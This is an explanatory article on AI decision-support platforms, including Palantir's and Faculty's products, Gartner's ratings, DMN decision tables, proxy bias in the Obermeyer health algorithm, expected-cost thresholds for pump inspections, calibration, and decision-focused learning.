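# AI decision-support platforms: connecting models to data and decisions while people stay in control

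## What a decision-support platform is and what it is made of

An AI decision-support platform is software that connects an organisation's data, its predictive or language models and its decision rules. It shows a person a recommendation, carries out what that person chooses and records the choice. A hospital might use one to decide which patients to see first, or a manufacturer to decide which orders to fill when material runs short. Most vendors now call this software a "decision intelligence platform", and the research company Gartner published its first comparative rating of such products in January 2026.

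Three more familiar kinds of software do part of the job. A dashboard displays figures, but the reader has to decide what to do about them and then do it in another program. A model on its own turns inputs into a prediction, such as a 30% chance that a supplier will deliver late. That number isn't enough to decide whether to buy elsewhere, because the decision also depends on what a late delivery would cost and what the other supplier charges. A fully automated system makes the decision and acts on it without anyone looking at the case. According to SD Times, a software trade publication that interviewed the Gartner analyst Kjell Carlsson, organisations reserve full automation for low-risk, highly standardised work such as small credit decisions and instant car-insurance quotes.

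Commercial products range from decision support to automation. *Magic Quadrant for Decision Intelligence Platforms* (Pidsley and Idoine, 2026), Gartner's January rating, sorts them by how much control a person keeps. Some act only after explicit human approval. Others, including SAS Viya, act unless a person rejects the decision afterwards. Aera's product acts and people review its decisions later, while FICO's acts without review unless a need arises. All carry the same market label, so a buyer cannot tell from the label whether a person decides anything.

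### One case, from data to outcome

Palantir, an American company that sells data software to governments and large firms, gives an example that covers all the parts of a platform in *Why create an Ontology?*. Onyx Incorporated, a fictional maker of medical equipment, faces a disruption at a major supplier of the raw materials for its surgical masks. Palantir wrote the example to explain and promote its own product, so it shows how the parts are supposed to fit together but doesn't show how well they work.

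The first component is data. Onyx has joined its records of suppliers, warehouses, plants, distribution centres and customers into one description of these things and the links between them (a semantic layer, which Palantir calls an ontology). A manager can start from the missing material and follow the links to every customer order now at risk. The second component is prediction. Analysts run forecasting and allocation models to simulate what would happen if they substituted other materials, including the effects on syringes and gloves, which draw on the same stock.

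The platform also needs a rule for ranking the possible plans. In its example, Palantir mentions production optimisers and the revenue that each shortage puts at risk, but it doesn't specify how to choose between plans when, for instance, the most profitable order and the most urgent one need the same material.

The recommendation comes from "Disruption Bot", an AI agent, which is a program in which a language model can use other software as tools. The agent searches the company's data, the reports on earlier disruptions and the available models, then proposes a reallocation plan. The plan uses a newer model that the supply-chain analysts had not yet considered. The plan's simulated consequences are kept in a sandbox, separate from the live data, and a human analyst gives the plan a final review.

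After approval, the platform sends the chosen action to the systems that carry it out, a step called write-back. In this example, it updates the warehouse system, three resource-planning systems and the production-planning system, each in the format that system accepts. According to Palantir, the platform also stores the data, models and actions behind the decision so that people and agents can learn from them. The company in the example is fictional, so Palantir reports no figures for masks shipped or orders saved.

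### From decision support systems to decision intelligence

The idea that a manager and a computer might share a decision is about sixty years old. In *A Brief History of Decision Support Systems*, Power treats Michael Scott Morton's doctoral research at Harvard as the turning point. In 1966, Scott Morton had marketing and production managers plan the output of laundry equipment together, using a screen and a light pen connected by modem to two mainframes.

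Five years later Gorry and Morton (1971), in *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, worked out which decisions suit this arrangement. They borrowed the economist Herbert Simon's idea that deciding has three phases: noticing a problem, devising possible responses, and choosing one. A decision is structured if a definite procedure covers all three. Their example is simple stock control, with steady demand, reliable delivery times and known costs. When stock falls below a set level, a formula gives the quantity to reorder, and no manager needs to be involved. If no phase has a procedure, a computer can only fetch and display data. Semi-structured decisions fall in between, with one or two phases that no procedure covers, and Gorry and Morton expected interactive systems to help most with these. Onyx's shortage is semi-structured because stock records reveal the problem and models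 can generate plans, but choosing between customers takes judgement.

Their working paper used the phrase "management decision systems". According to Power, the version published in *Sloan Management Review*, also in 1971, was the first to use "decision support system". Power also reports that by 1980 Steven Alter had studied 56 of these systems and sorted them into seven types. The types ranged from electronic file drawers, which only retrieved data, through simulation and optimisation models to "suggestion models", which computed a specific decision for a well-understood task. Onyx's imaginary platform combines nearly all of these functions.

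Meanwhile, other programmers were trying to put experts' judgement into software. MYCIN, a clinical expert system that Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford University in the 1970s, applied several hundred if-then rules to suggest antibiotics for serious infections, and it could display the rules behind a conclusion when a doctor asked. It never entered routine clinical use. Business rules engines applied if-then rules to an organisation's own policies. Carlsson told SD Times that the "digital decisioning" platforms of the late 1990s and early 2000s were all about automating decisions, and he sees today's market as an extension of rules engines with machine learning and generative AI added. Today's products therefore descend from both systems that kept managers involved in decisions and systems that automated them, which may be why one label covers such different degrees of human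 control.

The newer term, decision intelligence, is used loosely. TechTarget's *What is decision intelligence?* notes that Gartner uses it narrowly, for documenting and engineering how decisions are made, while vendors tend to mean a set of tools. In *The Decision Intelligence Handbook*, Pratt and Malcolm present it as a method for tracing the path from actions to desired outcomes. In a 2024 Gartner survey of data and analytics leaders, which Pidsley and Idoine cite, 33% of organisations had deployed decision intelligence and only 7% had no interest in doing so. Because the term can refer to a method as well as to tools, a firm could have answered yes because it had adopted a working practice, even if it owned no platform.

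Gartner's definition of the software is tighter. Pidsley and Idoine require six capabilities:

- modelling decisions explicitly, with defined inputs, flow and outputs;
- dividing work between people and software;
- building reusable decision services;
- executing decisions;
- monitoring them;
- governing them, with logs and audits.

Gartner's *Decision Intelligence Platforms Reviews and Ratings*, a public catalogue of 26 products, lists machine learning and AI agents only as optional features. A product qualifies for the category more by describing a decision explicitly than by the kind of AI that informs it. The catalogue applies this definition broadly. For example, one entry describes a company whose main business is energy efficiency.

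The Magic Quadrant is more selective. It rated 17 vendors, according to RelationalAI (2026), which was one of them. It divided them into Leaders, Challengers, Visionaries and Niche Players based on their ability to execute and the completeness of their vision. A high position is not evidence that a platform leads to better decisions. To be included, a vendor had to rank among the top 21 on an index of customer interest. Within "ability to execute", Pidsley and Idoine gave high weight to the product and to marketing execution, which includes web-search metrics and inquiries to Gartner about the vendor. They gave medium weight to customer experience, which included whether the software had delivered the expected benefits.

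### Faculty's Frontier and Palantir's ontology

Faculty, a London AI company founded in 2014, built its Frontier platform around decisions and their measured effects. Tom Oliver, Faculty's head of product, explains why in *The problem isn't AI. It’s that decisions are invisible* (Oliver, 2026). He asked a large pharmaceutical company whether its decisions on trial design in the previous quarter had shortened its time to market. The company had forecasting models, dashboards and a strong data science team, but nobody could answer because no one had recorded the decisions, the alternatives considered or the results. Oliver describes a chain from analysis to decision, action, event, changed state and metrics. He argues that analytics tools cover the beginning of this chain and performance reports cover the end, and that Frontier should cover the middle.

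Faculty (2025) describes a platform with three parts. The "Computational Twin" combines data, predictive models, optimisation algorithms and business rules into a simulation of how work flows through the organisation. The "Decision Hub" is where teams compare scenarios and keep audit trails. ADA is an agent that users can question in ordinary language.

Palantir breaks each operational decision into data, logic, action and security. Data are the information behind the decision. Logic is whatever evaluates the decision, from a simple business rule to a forecasting model. Action is the execution, and security is the permissions that govern the other three for both people and AI agents. Palantir claims that its ontology "represents the decisions in an enterprise, not simply the data". To support this, it cites the platform's records, which show when someone made a decision, which version of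 the data and which application they used, and what options were considered.

Oliver thinks the two companies work on different layers of the same problem. He says Palantir excels at sending engineers into messy organisations to get models working, but an organisation can have all of that and still lack infrastructure for the decisions the models should inform. He notes that Palantir is missing from the Magic Quadrant, which included Faculty as a Visionary.

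The omission is weaker evidence than it sounds. Pidsley and Idoine give Palantir an honourable mention and say that it did not meet their market-definition criterion, but they do not say which element it lacked. They describe its Foundry product as offering "custom-built decision intelligence solutions", so Gartner may have wanted a ready-made product instead. Microsoft missed the list on the same criterion. The press has not made Oliver's distinction either. Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026) calls Faculty a rival to Palantir, and Oliver himself concedes that the products overlap.

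Judging by the companies' descriptions, Faculty seems to start with a decision and work towards the business metric it should move, while Palantir starts with the things a business consists of and what each person or agent may do to them. Frontier's distinctive promise is to measure the effect of decisions, but that part was unfinished at the start of 2026. Oliver writes that customers can measure whether decisions moved their main performance indicators, yet Pidsley and Idoine list automatic tracking of each decision's business impact among Faculty's plans for the year. They also found Frontier limited in the depth and quality of its critical capabilities and little used among Faculty's customers. Faculty (2026), announcing the Visionary rating, called it further proof of the company's pedigree. Neither Oliver nor Palantir reports a measured improvement in any real customer's decisions.

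The consulting company Accenture (2026) completed its purchase of Faculty on 16 March 2026, a week after Oliver's essay appeared, for an undisclosed sum. Frontier joined Accenture's products, more than 400 Faculty staff moved across, and Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, became Accenture's chief technology officer. The product still carries the Faculty name. In June, Faculty (2026) released a Frontier development environment for teams that plan clinical trials.

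### The person who reviews the recommendation

Both companies rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes, and three terms help describe this arrangement. A recommendation is the option that the platform proposes for one case, based on a prediction. For example, if the platform predicts that a late delivery is likely, it might recommend moving the order to the other supplier. An override is a person's decision to choose a different option. A human in the loop is someone who must act before the recommendation takes effect, as Onyx's analyst must.

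People can rely on automated advice too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice when it is wrong, or to overlook a problem because the software did not flag it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject algorithmic advice that would have improved the decision, perhaps after seeing the algorithm fail once. Organisations want appropriate reliance, which means following the recommendations that are right and rejecting those that are wrong.

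The number of overrides is a poor measure of whether an organisation has achieved this. Suppose a platform picks the better of two options in 90 cases out of 100. A reviewer who approves everything ends up with 90 good choices. Another reviewer, who also can't tell good recommendations from bad but wants to look independent, rejects ten at random. On average, this reverses nine good recommendations and one bad one, leaving 82 good choices. Overrides improve the result only when the reviewer can tell, better than chance, which recommendations are wrong.

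Onyx's analyst is in a difficult position by this standard, because they have full authority to reject the plan on the screen but may have no good reason to. The plan comes from a model that the analysts had not considered, and the evidence for it is a simulation that uses the same data and platform. If the records leave out a clause in a supply contract, the recommendation and the simulation will be consistent with each other but both wrong.

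Approvals of this sort can also mislead the organisation later. Palantir suggests giving an agent more freedom as staff gain confidence in its performance, up to letting it act without review. If that confidence rests on a run of approvals, it is justified only if the approvals were sound. Comparing decisions with their later outcomes would be a better test, but SD Times expects resistance because leaders and managers are reluctant to adopt tools that track and judge their own decisions. Keeping people in control therefore takes more than an approval button, since a person who can refuse a recommendation may still be unable to judge it.

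## Describing the decision and setting the rule that turns a prediction into a recommendation

To judge a recommendation, a reviewer needs to know what the decision is for. Onyx's analyst, for example, had no stated rule for choosing between customers. A decision model provides this information. It is an explicit description of a decision's options, inputs, rules and objective, and of the person responsible. A team can write one on paper, and should do so before anyone trains a predictive model, because the description determines what the predictive model has to predict.

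Suppose a water company runs several hundred pumps and wants to catch failures before they happen. (The company and its figures are invented.) Its team would work through seven steps:

1. Name the decision as a question about one case at one time. "Should a crew inspect this pump this month?" is a decision, but "improve reliability" is not.
2. Name the owner. The head of maintenance answers for the rule, even if a planner approves each month's list.
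3. List the options, including doing nothing. Here, a crew either inspects the pump or leaves it alone.
4. List the inputs and check that each arrives in time. A vibration reading is no use if it comes in after the crews have left.
5. State the constraints, such as the number of crews and any inspections that the law requires.
6. State the objective in terms that allow comparison. The company wants the lowest expected total of inspection and failure costs.
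7. Ask whether a prediction would change the choice.

The last step can end a project early. If the law requires a crew to inspect every pump each month, a failure forecast won't change which pumps the crew inspects. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) makes the same point with a choice between two routes, one with a fixed cost of 1 and one whose cost varies with conditions such as the weather. A better forecast changes the choice only if it moves the expected cost of the second route across 1. Liu concludes that data collection should concentrate on conditions where that expected cost is close to 1, since more data elsewhere improves the forecast but not the choice. For the water company, it's worth refining the estimate for a borderline pump but not for one that is obviously sound or failing.

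### Writing the decision down in DMN

Decision Model and Notation (DMN) is a standard way to draw decision models and run them as software. The Object Management Group (OMG), a standards consortium, released version 1.0 in 2015. OMG's *Model Your Decisions with DMN* describes three levels of detail. A requirements diagram shows what each decision depends on. Tables and other boxed expressions hold the rules. The calculations are written in FEEL (Friendly Enough Expression Language). A team can stop at the diagram or fill in the other levels so that a computer can execute the model.

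Red Hat's *Decision Model and Notation (DMN)*, the manual for a commercial product, diagrams how to rebook passengers after a flight from San Diego to New York is cancelled. Two ovals represent the input data, a list of flights and a list of passengers. Two rectangles represent the decisions, who gets a seat first and on which flight. Rectangles with clipped corners hold reusable logic, such as the rule for ranking any two passengers. Connecting lines show which data or logic each decision needs. Another shape, the knowledge source, identifies the policy, document or committee behind a rule, but the software does not execute knowledge sources.

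The ranking rule is a short table that puts gold members before silver and silver before bronze. Within a tier, the passenger with more air miles goes first. Because the rule is explicit, anyone at the airline can object to it, for instance because it ignores passengers who will miss a connection. A less obvious rule assigns each passenger the first flight on the list that leaves later on the same route and has a free seat. This rule doesn't compare arrival times, so the result depends on how the list happens to be sorted.

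The diagram has no shape for an owner or an objective. According to OMG's data sheet, modellers can link decisions to organisations, metrics and business goals, but a team could easily leave out these links and still have a model that runs.

Each row of a decision table is a rule that pairs conditions with a result. If a case matches several rows, the table's hit policy determines what happens. Camunda's *Choosing the DMN hit policy* names seven policies, and Sparx Systems defines each in a line. Red Hat gives the example of a shop that offers one discount to students and another to military personnel. The table below shows what each policy would do for a customer who is both, assuming that the first row gives students 10%, the second gives military personnel 15%, and the modeller has ranked 15% above 10%.

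| Hit policy | When several rows match | Result for this customer |
|---|---|---|
| Unique | Error | Error |
| Any | One result if all the rows agree, otherwise an error | Error |
| Priority | The result that the modeller ranked highest | 15% |
| First | The result of the first matching row | 10% |
| Collect | All results in no fixed order, or their sum, minimum, maximum or count | 25% if the modeller chose the sum |
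| Output order | All results, in the modeller's ranking | 15%, 10% |
| Rule order | All results, in row order | 10%, 15% |

Unique is the default, and it suits the water company because it exposes contradictions. Suppose one row recommends inspection whenever the expected benefit exceeds the cost, and another recommends leaving any pump inspected in the past 30 days. A pump inspected last week that still looks risky matches both rows. Under Unique, someone has to decide which rule wins, whereas under First the higher row wins, perhaps without anyone noticing. Red Hat's note on implementing the specification describes First as common but not good practice, because it doesn't give a clear overview of the logic. Software can find many of these conflicts before a table goes live. Apache KIE's *DMN* describes an open-source engine that checks tables for gaps and overlaps, although no such check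 can determine whether a rule is sensible.

### Putting a predictive model into the decision model

A machine-learning model supplies one input to a DMN decision and can be connected in two ways. The first is to embed the trained model in the decision model, using a model-exchange file format such as PMML. In a lending example in Red Hat's manual, a piece of reusable logic calls a PMML model. The second is to run the predictive model elsewhere and pass its output to the decision as input data. Either way, a prediction such as a 10% failure probability enters the decision table like any other number, and the rules for acting on it stay visible and separate from the model.

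Embedding a model has limits. The list of open issues for OMG's *Decision Model and Notation* (DMN) includes three complaints from James Taylor of Decision Management Solutions. He reported that DMN has no link to functions written in Python, the language that machine-learning programmers use, and that its functions cannot call external services. They therefore could not call a language model hosted on a supplier's servers, so the model's output would have to arrive as input data. Taylor also called knowledge sources unfit for machine learning because they have no structured place to record how a model was trained or on what data, so a team has to keep that information elsewhere.

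Another open issue, raised in 2021 by Greg McCreath of Montera, an Australian firm, is that DMN requires a decision to use any reusable logic connected to it but does not require it to use connected data. The water company's diagram could therefore show a failure forecast feeding the inspection decision even if the table ignored the forecast. To find out whether the forecast affects the recommendation, a reviewer has to read the rules or change the forecast and see whether the recommendation changes.

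Buyers should also ask which version of DMN a product supports. OMG's *Decision Model and Notation* (2024) lists version 1.5, from August 2024, as the latest formal version and the one to follow for compliance, with 1.6 and 1.7 as betas. OMG's *Decision Model and Notation 1.6 RTF*, a record of changes, shows that support for ONNX, a second format for exchanging trained models, arrived only with the 1.6 beta. The supported version varies widely by product. According to Oracle's *About Decision Model Notation*, Oracle Integration supports 1.1, while Red Hat's manual describes a design tool for 1.2. IBM's product has supported 1.6 since September 2025, according to Amer, C and Shaji (2025), who call that version official even though OMG still lists it as a beta. The standard also has three conformance levels, and only levels 2 and 3 require a product to execute decisions as well as draw them.

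Version 1.6 introduces an optional language, B-FEEL, that could hide a broken prediction. In ordinary FEEL, a calculation on missing or invalid data returns "null", which a rule can detect. Amer and colleagues explain that B-FEEL returns zero for many of these calculations. If a sensor fault leaves a pump's failure probability blank and the company multiplies that blank by the cost of a failure, B-FEEL gives an expected loss of £0, and the pump looks safe. FEEL remains the default, but in September 2026 Octavian Patrascoiu of Goldman Sachs reported that the standard does not define what happens when a table compares a number with text. An engine might move on to the next rule or abandon the whole table. The water company can avoid both problems by first checking that the probability is a number between 0 and 1, and referring the pump to a person if it isn't.

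### Choosing what to predict

A clear and consistent decision model can still produce bad recommendations if the predictive model estimates the wrong thing. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm widely used in American healthcare to select patients for extra help with complex health needs. It predicted each patient's future healthcare costs and treated high predicted costs as a sign of high need.

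Sicker patients generally cost more to treat, which makes cost a plausible substitute, but spending also depends on access to care. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* explains that the health system had historically spent less on Black patients than on other patients with a comparable burden of illness, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores. According to *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*, Obermeyer and colleagues found that correcting the problem would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving additional support from 17.7% to 46.5%.

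Even a model that forecast costs perfectly would still have ranked a patient with poor access to care below an equally ill patient with good access. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the model would have passed a conventional validity check, because cost is easy to measure and the model predicted it reliably. The mistake was the choice of target, a problem that *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* calls label bias. Its checklist covers whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs.

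The checklist also states that algorithms of this kind create disparities in decisions about tens of millions of patients, but the 2019 study alone can't establish that figure. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that Obermeyer and colleagues examined a single algorithm at one academic medical centre and warned that their findings might not apply elsewhere. They later developed a corrected algorithm that still predicted risk, but more fairly and accurately.

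The water company could make a similar mistake. Repair orders are easy to count, so its analysts might train a model to predict them instead of failures. But crews write repair orders only for the pumps they visit. A remote pump that often stops for a few hours and restarts might have hardly any, and crews following the model's predictions would return to the pumps they already see most. To test a proxy, the analysts could look for cases where it differs from the real target and check whether those cases have something in common, such as location.

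Past decisions can distort the target too. Suppose crews have inspected the ten riskiest pumps every month for years and prevented most of their failures. A model trained on those records would rate the pumps as safe because they rarely failed, and if the company then stopped inspecting them, they would start to fail. The company needs to predict whether a pump will fail if nobody inspects it, so the analysts have to learn from periods without inspections or adjust for past inspections.

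### The expected-cost rule

With the right target, the company can work out how high the risk must be to justify an inspection. The calculation needs four quantities:

- *p*, the probability that the pump will fail before its next routine service if nobody inspects it;
- *e*, the share of those failures that an inspection prevents;
- *L*, the loss from one failure;
- *C*, the cost of one inspection.

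If the company leaves the pump alone, its expected cost is *p* × *L*. If it inspects, it pays *C* for certain and still suffers the failures that the inspection doesn't prevent, so its expected cost is *C* + *p* × (1 − *e*) × *L*. Inspection is cheaper when

*C* + *p* × (1 − *e*) × *L* < *p* × *L*.

Subtracting *p* × (1 − *e*) × *L* from both sides leaves

*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*.

The left side is the expected loss that an inspection would prevent, and the right side is the inspection's cost. Dividing both sides by *e* × *L* gives the rule, which is to inspect when *p* is greater than the threshold *C* / (*e* × *L*).

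At the water company, an inspection costs £400, a failure costs £8,000, and inspection prevents 80% of failures. The threshold is therefore 400 / (0.8 × 8,000), or 6.25%.

| Probability of failure | Expected cost of leaving the pump | Expected cost of inspecting it | Expected gain from inspecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | £400 | £480 | −£80 |
| 6.25% | £500 | £500 | £0 |
| 10% | £800 | £560 | £240 |
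| 20% | £1,600 | £720 | £880 |

The threshold is far below 50%. A pump with a 10% risk of failure will probably keep running, but inspecting it is the right choice because a failure costs 20 times as much as an inspection. At that risk, about nine in ten of the pumps the crew visits would not have failed. Staff may take these visits as evidence that the software is wrong, so the company should explain the calculation beforehand.

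The threshold is only as accurate as the three numbers used to calculate it. If inspections prevent 50% of failures instead of 80%, the threshold rises to 10%. If they still prevent 80% but the pump supplies a hospital and a failure would cost £40,000, the threshold falls to 1.25%. The company should therefore calculate a threshold for each pump or class of pump instead of applying 6.25% everywhere.

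The share of failures that an inspection prevents, *e*, is often the least reliable number, because a model that predicts failures gives no information about it. The company can learn it only by comparing similar pumps with and without inspections, ideally after choosing at random which ones to inspect. The loss, *L*, has to include the repair bill, but the head of maintenance must also judge how much weight to give to homes without water. Putting the figure in the decision model lets others challenge that judgement.

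The rule also assumes that the company cares only about average costs. This is reasonable for a company with hundreds of pumps and losses it can absorb, since good and bad luck will largely cancel out. It is less suitable if a single failure could bankrupt the company or kill someone. In that case, the company might add a fixed limit on acceptable risk to the decision model as a constraint.

### When 10% does not mean 10%

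The expected-cost rule treats the model's output as a real probability, so it is essential that the model is calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives each pump in a group a 10% risk of failure, about one in ten will fail.

Suppose that only 5% of those pumps would fail. The platform shows an expected gain of £240 per inspection, but the company loses £80 on average. Over 100 inspections, it loses £8,000 instead of gaining the expected £24,000. The platform's arithmetic is correct, and the planner sees no reason to object.

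A model can rank pumps in exactly the right order and still misstate their risks. If it doubles every true risk, the order stays the same, so a test that measures only ranking won't detect the error. For a separate check, the analysts can group past predictions by size and compare the average prediction in each group with the share of pumps that failed.

Small groups can mislead analysts when they check a model's calibration. Among 40 pumps with a predicted risk of 10%, about four should fail. If only two do, the observed rate is 5%, but two or fewer would fail about 22% of the time even if the model were perfectly calibrated. If 20 out of 400 fail, the observed rate is again 5%, but a result that low would occur less than once in a thousand times if the model were perfectly calibrated. The analysts should collect more data in the first case and correct the model in the second. They will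 also have to repeat the check after launch, because the relationship between predictions and failures can change as pumps age.

A calibrated model doesn't necessarily separate high-risk cases from low-risk ones. If 100 pumps all receive a prediction of 10%, but 50 are old with a true risk of 15% and 50 are new with a true risk of 5%, the model is still calibrated for the group as a whole. Inspecting all 100 pumps gains £24,000 on average. Inspecting only the old ones would gain £28,000, because each inspection of a new pump loses £80 on average. The company needs to check calibration within groups that might differ, such as pumps of different ages or at different sites, as well as across the whole fleet.

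### More pumps than crews

The threshold identifies which inspections are worth their cost, but the company may not have enough crews to do them all. Suppose 70 pumps pass the threshold this month and the crews can inspect only 40. Choosing the 40 with the highest probability of failure is right only if every failure costs the same and all inspections are equally expensive and equally effective.

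One pump has a 20% risk of failure, but its site has a backup, so a failure would cost only £3,000. Another has a 7% risk and supplies a factory, where a failure would cost £20,000. The expected gain from inspecting the first is 0.20 × 0.8 × £3,000 − £400, or £80, and from inspecting the second it is 0.07 × 0.8 × £20,000 − £400, or £720. Ranking by probability would put the first pump ahead, even though inspecting the second is worth nine times as much.

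The company should therefore calculate the net benefit of each inspection, *p* × *e* × *L* − *C*, rank the 70 pumps by that figure, and send crews to the top 40. DMN can express this procedure. Red Hat's airline model works the same way, sorting a waiting list and then filling the available seats.

If some inspections take longer than others, ranking them by net benefit per crew-day usually gives a good plan. Ranking by net benefit alone would put a three-day inspection that gains £900 ahead of one-day inspections that gain £400 each, even though three of those would gain £1,200 in the same time. If the plan must also account for travel times, different skills and deadlines, the company needs an optimiser, a program that searches for the best combination of inspections within those constraints.

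The ranking also helps with staffing decisions. If the 41st pump has an expected net benefit of £140, the company could pay a contractor up to £140 on top of the usual £400 to inspect it. The decision record should separate pumps that were not worth inspecting from the 30 that were worth inspecting but had no crew. If the platform marks both groups "no action", managers will not see what the shortage costs.

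A shortage of crews can also hide poor calibration. If the model estimates every pump's risk at twice its true value and inspections all cost the same, the order of the pumps does not change, and the company still picks the best 40. Some of those inspections may lose money, but the company loses much more if it hires extra crews to clear a backlog of inspections that aren't worth their cost.

### Training the model on the cost of the decision

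So far the company has trained a model to predict failures as accurately as possible, then used the predictions to choose which pumps to inspect. This method is called predict-then-optimise. An alternative is decision-focused learning, where developers train the model to reduce the cost of the decisions based on its predictions. *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) concludes from earlier work that this approach is valuable when better predictions do not lead to better decisions.

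A model with more accurate predictions can lead to a worse decision. Suppose there is time for one inspection, and inspecting pump A would gain £300 while inspecting pump B would gain £250. One model predicts £240 for A and £260 for B. Both predictions are close, but choosing the higher one means inspecting B, which costs the company £50. Another model predicts £900 for A and £500 for B. Its errors are far larger, but its higher prediction is for A, so the company loses nothing.

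Decision-focused learning scores models by that £50. Liu defines the loss formally as

*c* · *w\**(*ĉ*) − *c* · *w\**(*c*),

where *c* is the list of true costs, *ĉ* is the model's prediction of them, and *w\** is the decision that would be best if the costs in brackets were correct. The first term is the true cost of acting on the prediction, and the second is the lowest cost that the company could have achieved with perfect knowledge. The loss is zero whenever the prediction leads to a best decision, however inaccurate the prediction is.

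Liu's two-route example shows when this helps. A straight line fitted to the data in the usual way puts the switching point between the routes at 4 on the horizontal axis, when the true point is around 1. An alternative line puts the switching point in the right place, although its overall fit is much worse. The straight-line model is misspecified, which means that no version of it matches the process that produced the data. Since the line cannot match the data everywhere, it makes sense to choose where it should be accurate.

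If the model can match that process, ordinary training has the advantage. Liu explains that the decision loss discards much of the information in the data. A pump far from the threshold adds almost nothing to decision-focused training, because small changes in its predicted risk don't change the choice, but it still helps an ordinary model learn how age and vibration affect failures. *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize* (2026) cites a 2022 result by Hu and colleagues that ordinary training can learn faster in this situation, and infers that decision-focused methods are mainly useful when the model is misspecified. Developers rarely know whether theirs is, but they can train it both ways and compare the cost of the resulting decisions on data that neither version has seen.

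Decision-focused training is also harder to do. Most training methods improve a model through many small adjustments, each of which should reduce the loss slightly. In the two-pump example, raising the prediction for A from £240 to £250 does not reduce the loss, because the model still picks B. The loss stays at £50 until the prediction for A passes £260, when it falls to zero. Researchers therefore use substitute losses that change smoothly. Many methods also have to solve the optimisation problem repeatedly during training, which is slow for large problems. *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize* proposes a way to avoid this.

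To choose which pumps to inspect, the company needs only the expected benefit of each inspection, because the total benefit is a simple sum. Other decisions, such as how many spare motors to stock, need more than an average forecast, whichever method the company uses. Suppose each unused motor costs £100 and each missing one costs £900. The company should hold enough to meet demand 90% of the time, since 900 / (900 + 100) = 0.9. If it stocked only the average number required, it would run short far too often, so the model has to predict the level that demand will stay below with 90% probability. Liu describes this as predicting the quantity that the decision needs, which may be a threshold or a quantile instead of an average.

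Predict-then-optimise is the better starting point for a platform where people review recommendations, because a planner can check a calibrated 10% failure probability against later failures. A model trained only to choose the right pump might estimate a gain of £900 when the true figure is £300, and the planner could not use that estimate to judge whether the inspection was worthwhile. Predict-then-optimise is also easier to maintain. If the price of an inspection rises from £400 to £500, the company changes one number in its decision model and the threshold moves to 7.8%, whereas a model trained on the old costs may need retraining.

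Decision-focused learning is more attractive when the company makes the same decision thousands of times, its costs are stable and measurable, and a simple model keeps making expensive mistakes near the threshold. Even then, the company may want to keep an ordinary failure forecast, because staff can also use it to decide when to replace a pump.

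## Connecting data, models and actions in one system

The water company's decision model fits on a page, but using it every month requires data from several systems. Sensors measure vibration, an asset register lists each pump's age and site, and a maintenance system holds repair orders and crew schedules. A platform has to join these records, calculate a failure probability and an expected gain for each pump, and show the planner a list. It must then send the approved inspections to the maintenance system and later collect records of which pumps failed.

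Palantir's public documentation covers each of these steps in detail, including some ways they go wrong. Like the Onyx example, it describes how the product is meant to work.

### From source systems to objects

Data first passes through a pipeline, a program that copies records from the source systems, cleans them and puts them in a consistent format. The water company's pipeline might convert readings from two makes of sensor to the same unit. According to Palantir's *Platform overview*, a pipeline can also use a language model to classify or summarise text, so a crew's note about a noisy motor could become the entry "worn bearing". An error at this stage affects every model and screen that uses the result.

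The semantic layer then maps the pipeline's tables to the entities and events they describe. Palantir's *Core concepts* defines four building blocks. An object type is a kind of entity or event, such as a pump or an inspection. A property is a characteristic of an object type, such as a pump's age. A link type is a relationship between two object types, such as a pump supplying a site. An action type defines a permitted change, such as scheduling an inspection. This lets a planner ask for every pump that supplies a hospital without knowing which tables hold the data.

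Building this layer forces the company to settle its definitions. If the maintenance team counts every unplanned stop as a failure and the finance team counts only replacements, the company must choose one meaning or create two properties with different names.

Other suppliers describe data in much the same way. Microsoft uses entities, properties with declared types and units, and relationships that can have rules about how many things they connect. Palantir's *The Ontology system* rejects the term "semantic layer" for the company's product because the ontology also includes logic, actions and security. The product does cover more than a description of data, which makes it harder to replace.

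### Binding a forecast, a rule and an optimiser to the same pump

Palantir uses the word "model" to cover machine learning, forecasts, optimisers, physical models and business rules. Each registered model consists of the trained model and an adapter, which is code that specifies how the platform loads and runs the model.

Palantir's *Models in the Ontology* sets out how to use a model on live data. A developer creates the model, deploys it, wraps it in a function (a small program with defined inputs and outputs) and calls that function from an application. At the water company, three functions could work on the same pump objects:

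- The forecast reads a pump's age and vibration and returns its probability of failure.
- The business rule reads that probability and the pump's costs, then returns the expected gain from an inspection.
- The optimiser reads the expected gains for all the pumps, along with the crews' locations and hours, and returns a schedule.

If someone updates the cost of a failure at one site, the rule and the optimiser both use the new figure, even if it is wrong.

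Palantir presents reuse as an economy of scale, because a forecast made for one purpose is immediately available for others. But reuse can mislead people if the property that holds the forecast has a vague name. The pump-failure forecast assumes no inspections. A team ordering spare motors needs to know how many pumps will fail given the inspections crews will carry out, so it would order too many if it used this forecast. A name such as "failure probability before next service, without inspection" would make the mistake less likely.

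The company can run the forecast live each time a planner opens a pump's page, or in batches, perhaps every night. Batches suit a monthly inspection list because everyone sees the same figures. A live forecast is more useful when a new alarm could change the decision within minutes.

Rules need as much version control as models. Palantir's *Foundry Rules* describes a tool for writing business rules without code, and its *Object model* explains an optional process for reviewing changes to them. Each proposed change has an author, time, status and reviewer, and shows exactly what would change.

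### Testing a change without touching live data

Suppose the head of maintenance wants to know what would happen if two crews moved to another depot. She can test the move in a scenario, a sandbox in which the platform applies changes on top of the live data. Functions that run inside the scenario use the new depot as the crews' location, while everyone else still sees the old one. The live data changes only when someone merges the scenario, which is a separate action with its own permissions.

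According to Palantir's *Scenarios [Beta]*, the platform updates each scenario with live data every ten minutes, so a plan that looked best at 10:00 may come second at 11:00 even if nobody has edited it. The platform also deletes scenarios after 30 days by default. Palantir's *Store scenario metadata as objects* says saved scenarios provide a durable audit trail, but the default deletion removes the saved object too. A company that wants to keep the comparison behind a decision should copy the results into the decision record.

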